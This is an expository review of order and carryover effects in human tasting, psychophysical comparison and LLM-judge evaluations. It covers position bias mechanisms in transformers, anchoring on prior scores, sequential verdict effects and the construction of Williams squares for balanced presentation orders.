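There is much more evidence on tasters. Consumer studies going back to the 1950s, including *Presentation Order Effects in Product Taste Tests* (Dean, 1980), found an advantage for the first option.

An experiment with wine shows how large this advantage can be. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 people between two and five glasses to taste and asked for their favourite. The tasters expected different wines of one grape variety, but every glass held the same wine, so any consistent preference had to come from the procedure. Of the 32 people who tasted two glasses, about 70% chose the first. The paper's test statistic implies that this was 22 people, which gives a wide margin of error, from about 51% to 82%. In every longer sequence, people also chose the first glass more often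 than the second or third. With four or five glasses, people who knew more about wine also favoured the last one.

The largest body of evidence comes from *The First Position Effect*, a meta-analysis of 80 consumer tests in which people rated samples one after another. On average, people rated their liking for the first sample 0.25 standard deviations above their average for the later ones (standard error 0.02). If these differences follow a bell curve, about 60% of people rate the first sample above their average for the rest. People who had taken part in such tests before showed the same effect as newcomers. The effect was smaller, at 0.11, in 20 projects where trained panels rated intensity instead of liking.

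Expertise doesn't remove the effect either. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the expert judges on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking competition, favoured the first dish they tasted in the blind technical challenge.

In long sequences, tasters can instead favour the last item. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) found an advantage for the last whisky in a long tasting, even after accounting for the whiskies' age and alcohol content.

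### How order can decide a product test

The market research company Ipsos analysed 22 studies in which people tried two unlabelled products, one after the other, and rated each on a seven-point scale. In each study, around 200 people tried product A first and around 200 tried B first. *Understanding the Order Effects in Sequential Monadic Product Tests* (Reynolds, 2013) gives the average ratings by position for 14 of the studies. Products scored lower when tried second in 21 of 28 cases, and the average drop was about a quarter of a point.

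Three of the studies show what this can do to a comparison:

| Study | A, tried first | B, tried after A | B, tried first | A, tried after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter or margarine, US | 5.52 | 5.17 | 5.69 | 5.44 |
| Personal care, UK | 5.64 | 4.56 | 5.63 | 5.43 |
| Soup, seasoning or sauce, Mexico | 5.83 | 4.78 | 5.31 | 5.77 |

In the butter study, people gave the higher rating to whichever product they tasted first. A company that always served the same product first would have concluded that it was the better one. Across both orders, A and B scored almost the same, at 5.48 and 5.43. The Mexican study had a clear winner, since A scored higher in both orders.

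In six of the 14 studies, whichever product people tried first had the higher average, although in one of these the margin in one order was only 0.01. In the other eight, the same product had the higher average in both orders, so there was no study in which the product tried second won both times.

The British study shows that the drop can also depend on the product. A and B scored the same when people tried them first, but in second position A fell by 0.21 and B by 1.07. B may have scored lower because people compared it with A, in which case part of its drop is carryover. A test with only two products can't separate carryover from the effect of position.

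### Tasting and reading

These findings don't transfer directly to labellers. The wine tasters had about 25 seconds with each glass and a 10-second gap before the next, so they had to compare each new wine with their memory of earlier ones. A labeller can usually see both responses and reread either one. That should weaken any effect of fading memory, and it fits the small position effects that Watts and colleagues and Zouhar and colleagues found. But labellers still read one response before the other, and with two long answers on a phone, they may remember little of the first by the end of the second, which makes the task more like tasting.

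People still favour some positions when they see all the options at once, but it is harder to predict which ones. *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, a review, reports an advantage for the first name on a ballot, for bottles in the middle of a supermarket shelf, and for dishes at either end of a restaurant menu section or list. A labelling screen could have its own pattern, which could change with the layout.

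The cause of the first-item advantage also affects whether we should expect it in text. *The First Position Effect* attributes the advantage to physiology, such as a palate that becomes less sensitive after the first sample. That explanation would give no reason to expect the advantage in readers. Mantonakis and colleagues argue that tasters treat the first wine as their favourite until a later one beats it. People could do the same with chatbot answers.

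## Why does order change a comparison?

Order can change a comparison because the judge may lean towards one answer whatever the items are, or may give the two items different weights. Experiments on people support both explanations. In language models, order can affect a verdict only through two parts of the architecture, but those parts do not determine which response benefits.

In 1860, Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, reported that when people lift two weights in turn, the first tends to seem lighter. He named this effect of order the time-order error. *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* notes that researchers have since found such errors in hearing, vision and taste. The error is positive when people overestimate the first item and negative when they underestimate it. Thurstone's basic model does not account for the error, because it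 predicts that two equal weights will each win half the time in either order.

### Response bias and unequal weighting

A response bias is a tendency to give one answer, such as "the first", regardless of the items. For every pair, the simplest form of this bias adds the same number to the log-odds of choosing the first item.

The psychologist Åke Hellström proposed a different cause, the sensation-weighting model. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, explain that people don't compare two sensations directly. They blend each one with a reference level, which is roughly what they have come to expect from such items, and the blend can differ between the first item and the second. On the log-odds scale, if A comes first, the log-odds that A beats B are

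k + w₁·q_A − w₂·q_B,

where q is an item's latent quality, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the first and second positions, and k is the order term. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with k = 0 and both weights equal to 1.

To see what unequal weights do, write w̄ for the average of the two weights. Then w₁ = w̄ + ½(w₁ − w₂) and w₂ = w̄ − ½(w₁ − w₂), and the formula becomes

k + w̄(q_A − q_B) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(q_A + q_B).

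The middle part is the ordinary comparison. The last part depends on the sum of the two qualities, so under unequal weights the order effect depends on how good the pair is overall. The table gives the first item's chance of winning when both items are equally good:

| Quality of both items | Response bias only (k = 0.4, equal weights) | Unequal weights only (k = 0, w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
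| +1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| −1 | 60% | 60% |

When people give the first item less weight, they choose the second more often if both items are good and the first more often if both are poor. This makes sense if people partly forget the first item and fill the gap with something average, which makes a good item seem worse and a bad one seem better.

When the weights are unequal, adding the same number to every quality changes the last part of the formula, but adjusting k can cancel that change, so the value of k depends on where the analyst puts zero. It is better to test whether the order effect differs between good and poor pairs, because that difference stays the same wherever zero is placed.

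### Evidence from people

One way to check for a response bias is to change the question. Hellström and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged either the second item against the first or the first against the second. The time-order error hardly changed between the two questions, although a habit of giving a particular answer should have made it differ.

An older loudness experiment by Hellström gives further evidence. Listeners compared 16 pairs of sounds under each of 16 combinations of duration and delay. Hellström fitted two weights and a free constant for each combination, and found that the weights closely predicted the constants. Using that relationship cut the model from 49 parameters to 36, while the unexplained variance rose only from 3.5% to 4.9%. A response bias unrelated to the weights would not have allowed this simplification.

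Hellström and colleagues then tried to change the time-order error by changing what people expected. Students compared two successive time intervals, each marked by brief flashes of light, and said which was longer. In one experiment, the standard interval stayed the same throughout a block of trials. In the next, with different students, each block mixed two standards, either 100 and 215 milliseconds or 464 and 1,000 milliseconds. If people blend the first interval with a typical one, mixing should make the first interval seem longer on trials with the shorter standard and shorter on trials with the longer standard.

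The error moved in the predicted direction for all four standards. It rose by 5.2% of the standard's length at 100 milliseconds and 6.0% at 464, and fell by 4.8% at 215 and 8.7% at 1,000. Most shifts were smaller than predicted, but a constant response bias would not produce this pattern.

Response bias still accounted for much of the difference between individuals in the same study, but it contributed only moderately to the average error. People may also lean towards a position only when they are unsure. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalyses published data, finds strong and widespread order effects, and proposes a model in which undecided people have to guess. If their guesses favour one position, the bias will be largest on close pairs. A forced choice between two similar chatbot answers creates the same situation.

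### Order and sensitivity

When the weights are unequal, people should also notice differences more easily in the position with the greater weight. This is because improving the first item by one unit changes the log-odds by w₁, while improving the second by one unit changes them by w₂.

Experimenters test this by keeping one item fixed, varying the other and measuring the smallest difference people can reliably detect. That difference is usually smaller when the varying item comes second, so the second item usually has more weight. In the 2020 study, the fitted weights for one-second intervals were 0.43 for the first interval and 0.73 for the second.

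Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories. They found little support for the common assumptions that comparing successive items is unbiased and leaves sensitivity unchanged. They also ran an experiment comparing the usual task with one in which people gave a separate yes-or-no judgment with the same timing. The results did not fit the standard model, in which people take the difference between two sensations.

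Ulrich and Vorberg (2009) distinguished a shift towards one position from a change in sensitivity, and showed that ignoring order can distort estimates of how well people discriminate. A shift alone can cause this. Suppose someone would pick the better item 75% of the time without an order effect, and being first adds 1 to an item's log-odds of being picked while being second subtracts 1. They will pick the better item 89% of the time when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, this is 71%, which understates their ability to discriminate.

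Memory offers a simple explanation for the second item's advantage. In the internal reference model, which *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination* sets out, people compare the second item with a running reference:

new reference = g × old reference + (1 − g) × first item.

The first item has a weight of 1 − g and the second a weight of 1, so the second counts more whenever g is above zero. This could happen without the memory of the first item sliding towards the average. *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* points out that people might instead use the first item on some trials and the average on others. Over many trials, the results would look similar.

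The internal reference model cannot explain cases where the first item counts more, which Hellström and colleagues reported for very short intervals, including 100 milliseconds. Ellinghaus, Kelber and colleagues argue in *The Positive Type B Effect as a Procedural Artefact from Biased Staircases* that the measuring procedure may have created these cases. The procedure adjusts each comparison based on the person's last answer, and their simulations show that it can exaggerate the smallest detectable difference more in one order than in the other. Two experiments that used preset comparisons found no advantage for the first item. The evidence that the second item often counts more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the first sometimes does.

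### Taste and adaptation

In tasting, the first sample can change the sensation that the second produces. Lee (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Sensory Difference Tests Accounting for Sequence Effects*, had four people compare two samples of the same weak salt solution. They rinsed with water or salt solution before each sample and then said which sample was saltier:

| Rinse before first sample | Rinse before second sample | Times the first seemed saltier, out of 80 |
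|---|---|---|
| Water | Salt solution | 70 |
| Salt solution | Salt solution | 58 |
| Salt solution | Water | 14 |

The favoured position depended on the rinses. Adaptation can explain this, because a salty rinse makes the tongue less sensitive to salt, but a fixed preference for one position cannot.

Sensory scientists have built two models around this idea. One of them, sequential sensitivity analysis, ranks how easily a taster will detect each sample, given the sample just before it. The ranking predicts which tasting orders will make a difference easiest to notice, but not how much easier.

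The conditional stimulus model gives numerical strengths and treats "salt after water" and "salt after salt" as different stimuli, each with its own typical sensation and variation. Two products therefore need four bell curves instead of Thurstone's two. Ennis and O'Mahony (1995) introduced the idea in *Probabilistic Models for Sequential Taste Effects in Triadic Choice*, in which four people tasted distilled water and dilute salt solutions. They found they needed to account for only one previous sample. Their models also allowed for a response bias towards a position, so both explanations can apply at once.

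*The evolution of a model* (2007) uses conditional stimuli, samples whose taste depends on what was tasted before them, to explain why some three-sample tests are more sensitive than others. Tasters tend to find the odd sample more easily when it is strong and the other two are weak than when it is weak and the other two are strong. With two strong samples, a strong one more often follows another strong one, which dulls the taste of the second.

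Neither model explained the results when researchers moved from salt water to a real drink. In *Effects of order of tasting in sensory difference tests using apple juice* (2009), tasters tried to distinguish two very similar apple juices under several rinsing routines. The researchers built a new model in which adaptation accumulates over the three samples and a sample seems stronger when the taster mentally compares it with a weaker one, an effect called cognitive contrast. The new model fitted even the results for individual sequences, but they developed it to explain these data, so success on another drink would be more convincing.

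Adaptation and forgetting affect the weights in opposite ways. Let q stand for saltiness, and suppose the first sample dulls the second in proportion to its own strength, so that B tastes like q_B − c·q_A. The log-odds that A seems saltier are then

q_A − (q_B − c·q_A) = (1 + c)q_A − q_B,

which gives the first sample the greater weight. Forgetting gives it the smaller weight, as in the internal reference model. Which effect wins may depend on timing. Hellström and colleagues suggest that items close together interfere with each other, while memory loss matters more after longer delays.

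### Where order enters a language model

A language model turns a prompt into tokens and computes an internal representation of each one over many layers. Attention lets information from other tokens influence a token's representation. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask limits this to earlier tokens. The first response can therefore influence how the model represents the second, but not the other way around.

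Position encoding is the other source of order effects. It marks each token's position, which lets the strength of attention depend on the distance between tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that every other operation in the network gives the same result wherever a response appears. Without the causal mask and position encoding, the order of the responses could not affect the verdict.

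The causal mask and position encoding may push attention in opposite directions. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that the causal mask biases attention towards early tokens, and that this bias grows over successive layers. Common forms of position encoding favour nearby tokens, which partly offsets the bias.

Judges don't always favour the first response. Qwen1.5-4B and the much larger Qwen1.5-110B both have a causal mask and the same kind of position encoding, but they leaned in opposite directions on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer. The 4B model was right on 29.5% of pairs when the better response came first and 76.6% when it came second. For the 110B model, the figures were 87.2% and 75.7%.

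### Changing the model to find the cause

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) disturbed the two components separately and measured the effect on internal values that rise or fall steadily with a token's position. Blocking tokens 400 to 600 from attending to the first 400 tokens changed these values strongly, while subtracting 200 from the same tokens' position numbers had little effect. This suggests that the mask is the main source of those values, though the experiment did not measure verdicts.

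Wang and colleagues did measure verdicts. They stopped information from the first response reaching the second through attention, while leaving the position encoding in place. These are the shares of RewardBench's reasoning pairs that two judges got right:

| Judge | Attention between responses | Better response first | Better response second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
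| Llama-3-8B | Blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% |

After the change, Llama-3-8B switched from favouring the first response to favouring the second, which fits the theory that the mask favours early text and the encoding favours recent text. But Qwen1.5-7B favoured the first response even more, which the theory does not predict. Attention between the responses affects position bias, but the direction of the effect depends on the model.

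Wang and colleagues also built PINE, a method that provably gives the same verdict in both orders. It lets the two responses attend to each other and assigns their positions by relevance, as measured by the model's own attention scores, instead of by their order in the prompt. Judging a pair this way takes about twice as long as a single normal run.

The reported gains in accuracy call for more caution. Llama-3-8B got 73.4% of reasoning pairs right with PINE, compared with 65.3% with the responses shuffled. But shuffling should give an accuracy near the average of the two fixed orders, about 73.2%, and the reported figure is lower than the model's accuracy in either order. Compared with that average, PINE gained almost nothing. With Llama-3-70B, it gained about 3.5 points over that model's average for the two orders.

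What a model learns also matters. Each layer contains many attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention step with their own learned settings. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, switched off the few heads that contributed most to position bias in 41 judges. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also cut the bias on other benchmarks by 51%. All the heads in these models work under a causal mask, so the mask alone cannot explain why a few matter so much more than the rest. Much of the bias remained, so other parts of the network must contribute to it too.

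Developers can try to reduce the learned part of the bias through training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a judge for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. Such training could reduce the bias without revealing what caused it. To show that a pattern in the original training data was responsible, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on data with and without that pattern.

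Answer labels are another possible cause. Wang and colleagues mention earlier findings that models favour certain options, such as "A", in multiple-choice questions. A judge that outputs "A" too often will seem to favour the first response if that response is always labelled A. The ordinary swap test cannot distinguish a preference for the label from a preference for the position, because it moves the responses but not the labels. Researchers can tell them apart by also testing each order with the labels exchanged, so that the first response is sometimes B. A fixed preference for "A" is unlikely to explain most of Llama-3-8B's bias, since blocking attention between the responses reversed the bias without changing the labels.

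### Which human causes apply to models

Response bias has a direct counterpart in language models, because an AI judge can assign extra probability to "A" or "the first" regardless of what the responses contain. The conditional stimulus model has a partial counterpart. A taster's sensation of the second sample depends on the first sample, just as a language model's representation of the second response depends on the first response through attention. In both cases, the first item affects the second but not the reverse.

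Memory decay applies less directly to models than to people, because a model normally keeps its representation of every earlier token available. Position encoding can still reduce the influence of distant text, which could similarly lower the first response's weight.

AI models have no equivalent of palate fatigue, because they have no receptors that become less sensitive and each fresh call starts from the same state, however many comparisons came before it. Lee notes that carryover is minimal even in vision and hearing. Mental contrast between two answers could still affect a model's judgment, however, because it doesn't depend on taste receptors.

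When GPT-OSS-120b was the judge in Zarei and colleagues' experiment, order helped the first summary on some pairs and the second on others. Unequal weighting could explain this if good pairs favoured one slot and poor pairs the other, whereas a constant response bias would favour the same slot on every pair. Researchers could test for unequal weighting without access to the model's internals by having people rate each summary separately, grouping the pairs by their combined rating and measuring the order effect in each group. If the effect changes steadily from the poor pairs to the good ones, a single order term will not be enough to correct it.

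## How do earlier items affect later judgments, and which orders of presentation balance this?

An earlier item, or the verdict the judge has just given, can raise or lower the judgment of the next item. Tasters limit this carryover by rinsing, waiting or coming back another day. Experimenters balance what remains with a Williams square, a set of serving orders in which each item appears in each position, and directly follows each other item, equally often. LLM judges also show carryover when they judge many items in one prompt, but a developer can remove it by starting a new prompt for each item.

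### Contrast and assimilation

Contrast makes consecutive items seem more different than they are. For example, a mildly sweet juice may taste sour after a very sweet one. Assimilation, or convergence, makes consecutive items seem more alike. Tannic red wine leaves the mouth feeling dry, so a softer wine tasted next feels dry too. Fryer, Collins and Tomasino (2021), in *Evaluation of Different Interstimulus Rinse Protocols on Smoke Attribute Perception*, note that this dryness can build up from the first glass to the last.

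Whether a carryover effect counts as contrast or assimilation depends on both items. Suppose a medium-quality juice lowers the rating of whatever follows it. A poor juice then scores even lower, which widens the gap between the two. *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability* (Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues, 2018) classes this as contrast. If a good juice comes next instead, the same drop narrows the gap, which is assimilation.

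### Rinsing, waiting and tasting one product a day

Fryer and colleagues tested how well rinsing and waiting clear the long ashy aftertaste that wines can have when wildfire smoke has affected the vineyard. Tasters rated wines with low, moderate and high levels of smoke compounds, then rinsed, and every 30 seconds rated what they could still taste. They rinsed with water in one condition and with a pectin solution in another. In a third, they used mouthwash before tasting and water afterwards. Two minutes after a pectin rinse, the wines' ratings no longer differed measurably, which suggests that the smoke flavour had gone. After a water rinse, the smokiest wine still differed from the least smoky one. The flavour also cleared within two minutes in the mouthwash condition, but the mouthwash changed tasters' initial ratings of the wines.

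Waiting seems to have mattered more than the choice of rinse. When the researchers analysed the six flavours separately, the pectin and water rinses differed only for mixed berry. They found no sign with any rinse that one wine had changed the ratings of the next after a two-minute gap.

Serving one product per session leaves even more time between tastings. Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, compared tasting several products in one laboratory visit with tasting one a day at home. In the laboratory, the same vegan ramen scored 7.3 out of 9 when people ate it first and 5.4 when they ate it fifth. At home, its place in the order made no significant difference to its score.

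This is encouraging but not conclusive. People at home also cooked a whole packet for themselves, and participants chose their own group. Only 46 people ate five ramens in the laboratory, so the fifth-place score comes from about nine of them. Fullness could also explain the drop, since people eat the fifth bowl after four others, whatever those contain.

An almond drink in the same study showed the opposite pattern, scoring highest in the laboratory when it came last. It was the best liked of the four drinks, so contrast with the less-liked ones may have raised its score.

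### Carryover in human labelling

What labellers have just read or decided can change their next label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets and found that a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that labels changed with the order in which people read the items.

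In an interview for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), one labeller described how earlier texts may have affected their scores. Labellers scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, this labeller felt they might have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the following texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates contrast well.

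The previous verdict can affect a judgment, as can the previous item. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews studies of court decisions and loan applications in which a favourable decision made the next one less likely to be favourable. A common explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end. A loan officer who has just approved three applications might expect the fourth to be bad, whatever the first three were like. This effect is hard to separate from contrast in ordinary records, because good applications tend to get favourable verdicts.

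Carryover can also come from everything a judge has seen so far. In Wang and Pananjady's model, an item's score depends on its position and its rank among the items up to that point. The first skater in a competition can't be ranked against anyone, so judges may hold back high marks. In a figure skating study they cite, performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average.

Earlier items can also contain useful information. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers rated the emotion in short clips of people speaking. Some workers heard each speaker's clips in their original order, and others heard clips from all the speakers in random order. Ratings from the original order were closer to the speakers' own ratings. For example, when speakers were not under exam stress, the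 average gap between the crowd's and the speakers' ratings of how excited they were was 1.67 in the original order and 1.82 in random order. However, workers who heard the original order agreed with each other slightly less. Hearing earlier clips helps because consecutive clips belong to one story, but unrelated chatbot answers have no such connection, so any influence between them is an error.

### Showing an LLM judge an earlier score

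An earlier verdict included in an LLM judge's prompt can influence its judgment, even if it didn't make that verdict. This happens when a judge scores a model's draft and the software sends the revised draft back to a judge with the old score attached.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured the effect with 20 fixed texts and eight judges. The texts were five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Each judge scored every text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

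- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules.
- The prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- The prompt said that the text was a revision, and gave an attempt number and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting a text, so it contained no information about quality. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature, or 192,000 calls in total. The table compares the condition with the prior score to the condition with no added information:

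| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The scores of seven judges, all but Llama-3.1-8B, fell by more than the choice of texts would explain. Neither of the two increases in acceptance is distinguishable from zero.

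GPT-4.1 gave one creative text an average score of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and prior score. Calling the text a revision therefore accounts for about a third of the drop. The rest may not come from the prior score alone, because the attempt number was added at the same time. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a matching prompt with an irrelevant number would be needed to tell the two apart.

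For that text, GPT-4.1's rating fell by about the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. But for one summary, its rating rose by about a quarter of a point for each extra point of prior score. The first pattern suggests a general penalty for texts that have already failed once, while the second is closer to classic anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen.

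Telling the judge to ignore the information did not reliably help. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with an explicit warning and 0.63 when the prompt required step-by-step analysis. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer had an effect, but the overall drop remained.

The warning worked better in a test on real data, 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. On messages that a previous classifier had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label.

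The two causes are easier to separate in the messages that the classifier had mislabeled, where performance dropped only when GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label. It corrected 21.6% of these messages with no added information, 23.0% when told only that it was looking at a revision, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label.

A sensible judge might treat an earlier score as evidence, and nobody told these judges that the scores were random. But a developer who asks for a second judgment usually wants an independent one. If the first verdict influences the second, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

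### The crossover model

In a crossover experiment, each assessor judges several items in turn. The classical model for the results is

rating = assessor + position + item + carryover from the previous item + error.

The assessor term accounts for people who give high or low scores to everything. The position term covers effects such as the advantage of going first. The item term is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The carryover term is the effect of the previous item on the current score, and is zero for the first item. If juice A has a carryover of −0.3, the next item scores 0.3 points lower.

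Torrico and colleagues fitted a version of this model to ratings from 540 people who tasted good, medium and poor grape juice. Ninety people tasted the juices in each of the six possible orders. The estimated carryover ranged from −0.15 to +0.10 points for liking of the colour and from −0.09 to +0.07 for overall liking, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. The good juice outscored the poor one by more than 3 points, so carryover this small could not change the ranking.

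Carryover might be larger in other settings, since tasters in this study had all three cups in front of them, drank water and ate crackers, and could taste a juice again. The researchers also tried a model in which each juice's carryover is proportional to its quality. With that model, they found a significant effect for colour, which they interpret as contrast. But the printed formula multiplies the constant by the quality of the current juice instead of the previous one, so it is unclear what the estimate measures.

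### Building a Williams square

Giving every item each position equally often does not balance carryover. In the serving orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each item appears once in each position, but B comes straight after A in three of the four orders, and C and D never do. If A lowers the rating of the next item by 0.8 points, B's average falls by 0.6 and the other averages don't change.

A Williams square balances both. For four items, one such square is:

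| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each column contains A, B, C and D once, so every item takes every position once. To check the carryover, list the neighbours in each row:

- ABDC gives AB, BD and DC.
- BCAD gives BC, CA and AD.
- CDBA gives CD, DB and BA.
- DACB gives DA, AC and CB.

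These are the 12 possible ordered pairs of different items, and each appears exactly once. With 40 assessors, an experimenter would assign ten to each order.

With the items numbered 0 to 3, the first row is the zigzag 0, 1, 3, 2, which is ABDC. Each new row adds 1 to every number in the row above, returning to 0 after 3. The zigzag works because its steps are all different. The step from 0 to 1 is 1, from 1 to 3 is 2, and from 3 to 2 is 3, counting forward from 3 to 0 and on to 2. Shifting the row then produces every pair that is one, two or three steps apart.

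With an odd number of items, no starting row can have this property. For three items, the row would need one step of 1 and one step of 2, which add up to 3 and lead back to the row's first item, so that item would appear twice. The same happens with any odd number n, because the steps from 1 to n − 1 add up to a multiple of n.

When the number of items is odd, two Latin squares can balance the order of presentation if the second reverses every row of the first. For three items, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB contain the adjacent pairs AB, BC and CA twice each. The reversed orders, CBA, ACB and BAC, contain BA, CB and AC twice each, so across all six orders each item immediately follows every other item twice. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) gives designs for n items that use n orders when n is even and 2n when n is odd.

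The rule may have exceptions, because not every balanced square comes from shifting a single row. Wiekvoet's *Carry-over balanced designs for 8 treatments* reports a reader's claim that a single balanced square exists for nine items.

*Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) brought Williams squares to consumer testing, with ready-made tables for 4 to 16 samples. *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research* (Hasted, Buck and Wakeling, 2001) offers alternatives for odd numbers of samples that work better when the number of participants is hard to predict.

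Even a Williams square leaves a small bias in plain averages. No item follows itself, so if A lowers the next item's rating by 0.8 points, the averages of B, C and D each fall by 0.2 while A's stays the same, giving A a 0.2-point advantage. Fitting the crossover model removes this advantage. *Change-over designs* (1970) describes another way to remove it, which is to serve the last item twice, so that ABDC becomes ABDCC. Each item then follows all four items once, including itself, so every average falls by the same amount.

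The square also balances only which item comes immediately before each one. If a very smoky wine affects the next two glasses, its effect on the second may still be spread unevenly across the other wines.

### Three LLM judges and 30 proposals

Developers often give an LLM judge a whole batch of items in one prompt. The judge writes its verdicts one after another, so each verdict can depend on those already written. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Every batch contained the same 30 research proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected each one. All three judges evaluated the same 200 batches, giving 6,000 verdicts each.

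Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). The other two judges showed a similar pattern.

Part of this gap would appear without any carryover. Rejected proposals are usually weak, and each proposal appears only once per batch, so the proposals left after a rejection are slightly better on average. With 30 proposals, this can create a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 points, which is below the lower end of the interval. In the opposite direction, some batches are judged more leniently than others, so acceptances tend to follow acceptances, which hides some of the carryover. Separating these influences requires a model.

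In Li and Ding's simplest version, the log-odds that the judge accepts an item are

quality of the item + β (if the judge accepted the previous item) + γ (if the item is first) + leniency of the batch.

Unlike the crossover model, this formula includes the judge's decision on the previous item but not the item itself. A weak proposal therefore affects the next one differently depending on whether the judge accepts or rejects it. For Gemini, β is −0.529, so a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 58% chance after an acceptance.

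Judges differ in how many earlier verdicts affect their next one. For Gemini, only the last verdict had a detectable effect. For GPT-5.4-mini, the last verdict and the one three places back both did. For Claude, each of the last three acceptances made another one less likely. Leniency also varied a lot between batches, especially for GPT-5.4-mini. A batch one standard deviation stricter than usual would lower a proposal's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 25%.

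To test the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches from each judge and predicted how often each verdict would follow each other verdict at distances of one, two and three places. Of the 36 observed rates, 34 fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals, most of which were narrow, so the model describes the sequences well. This doesn't prove that only the previous verdict carries over. Better proposals are accepted more often, so an influence from the previous proposal itself would look similar.

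The effect in Li and Ding's batches has the same direction as in the court and loan decisions, where one favourable decision made the next less likely. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, however, a low prior score lowered the new score. This may be because the prior score was for an earlier version of the same text, while each verdict in Li and Ding's batches was for a different proposal.

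### When a Williams square helps an LLM judge

If the previous verdict affects the next one, a Williams square still helps to balance that effect. Each item follows the same set of other items, so on average it also follows a similar mix of acceptances and rejections. Li and Ding prove that this balancing can reduce random variation when items are close in quality. They also prove that simply averaging verdicts over randomly shuffled batches will eventually find the best item if its lead is large enough.

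They measured the benefit in simulations, using the carryover and first-position effects they had estimated for Gemini and Claude. Six items competed, one of them slightly better than the other five. The table shows how often the best item had the highest acceptance rate:

| Batches | Gemini settings, random orders | Gemini settings, Williams square | Claude settings, random orders | Claude settings, Williams square |
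|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| 12 | 47.8% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% | 48.1% | 51.2% |

Accuracy stays near 50% because the simulation shrinks the best item's lead as the number of batches grows. The Williams square raised the rate of correct selection by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points with Claude's settings, but gave no gain with Gemini's. The standard error of each difference is about 0.7 points, so the smallest gain could be chance, but the other two probably are not.

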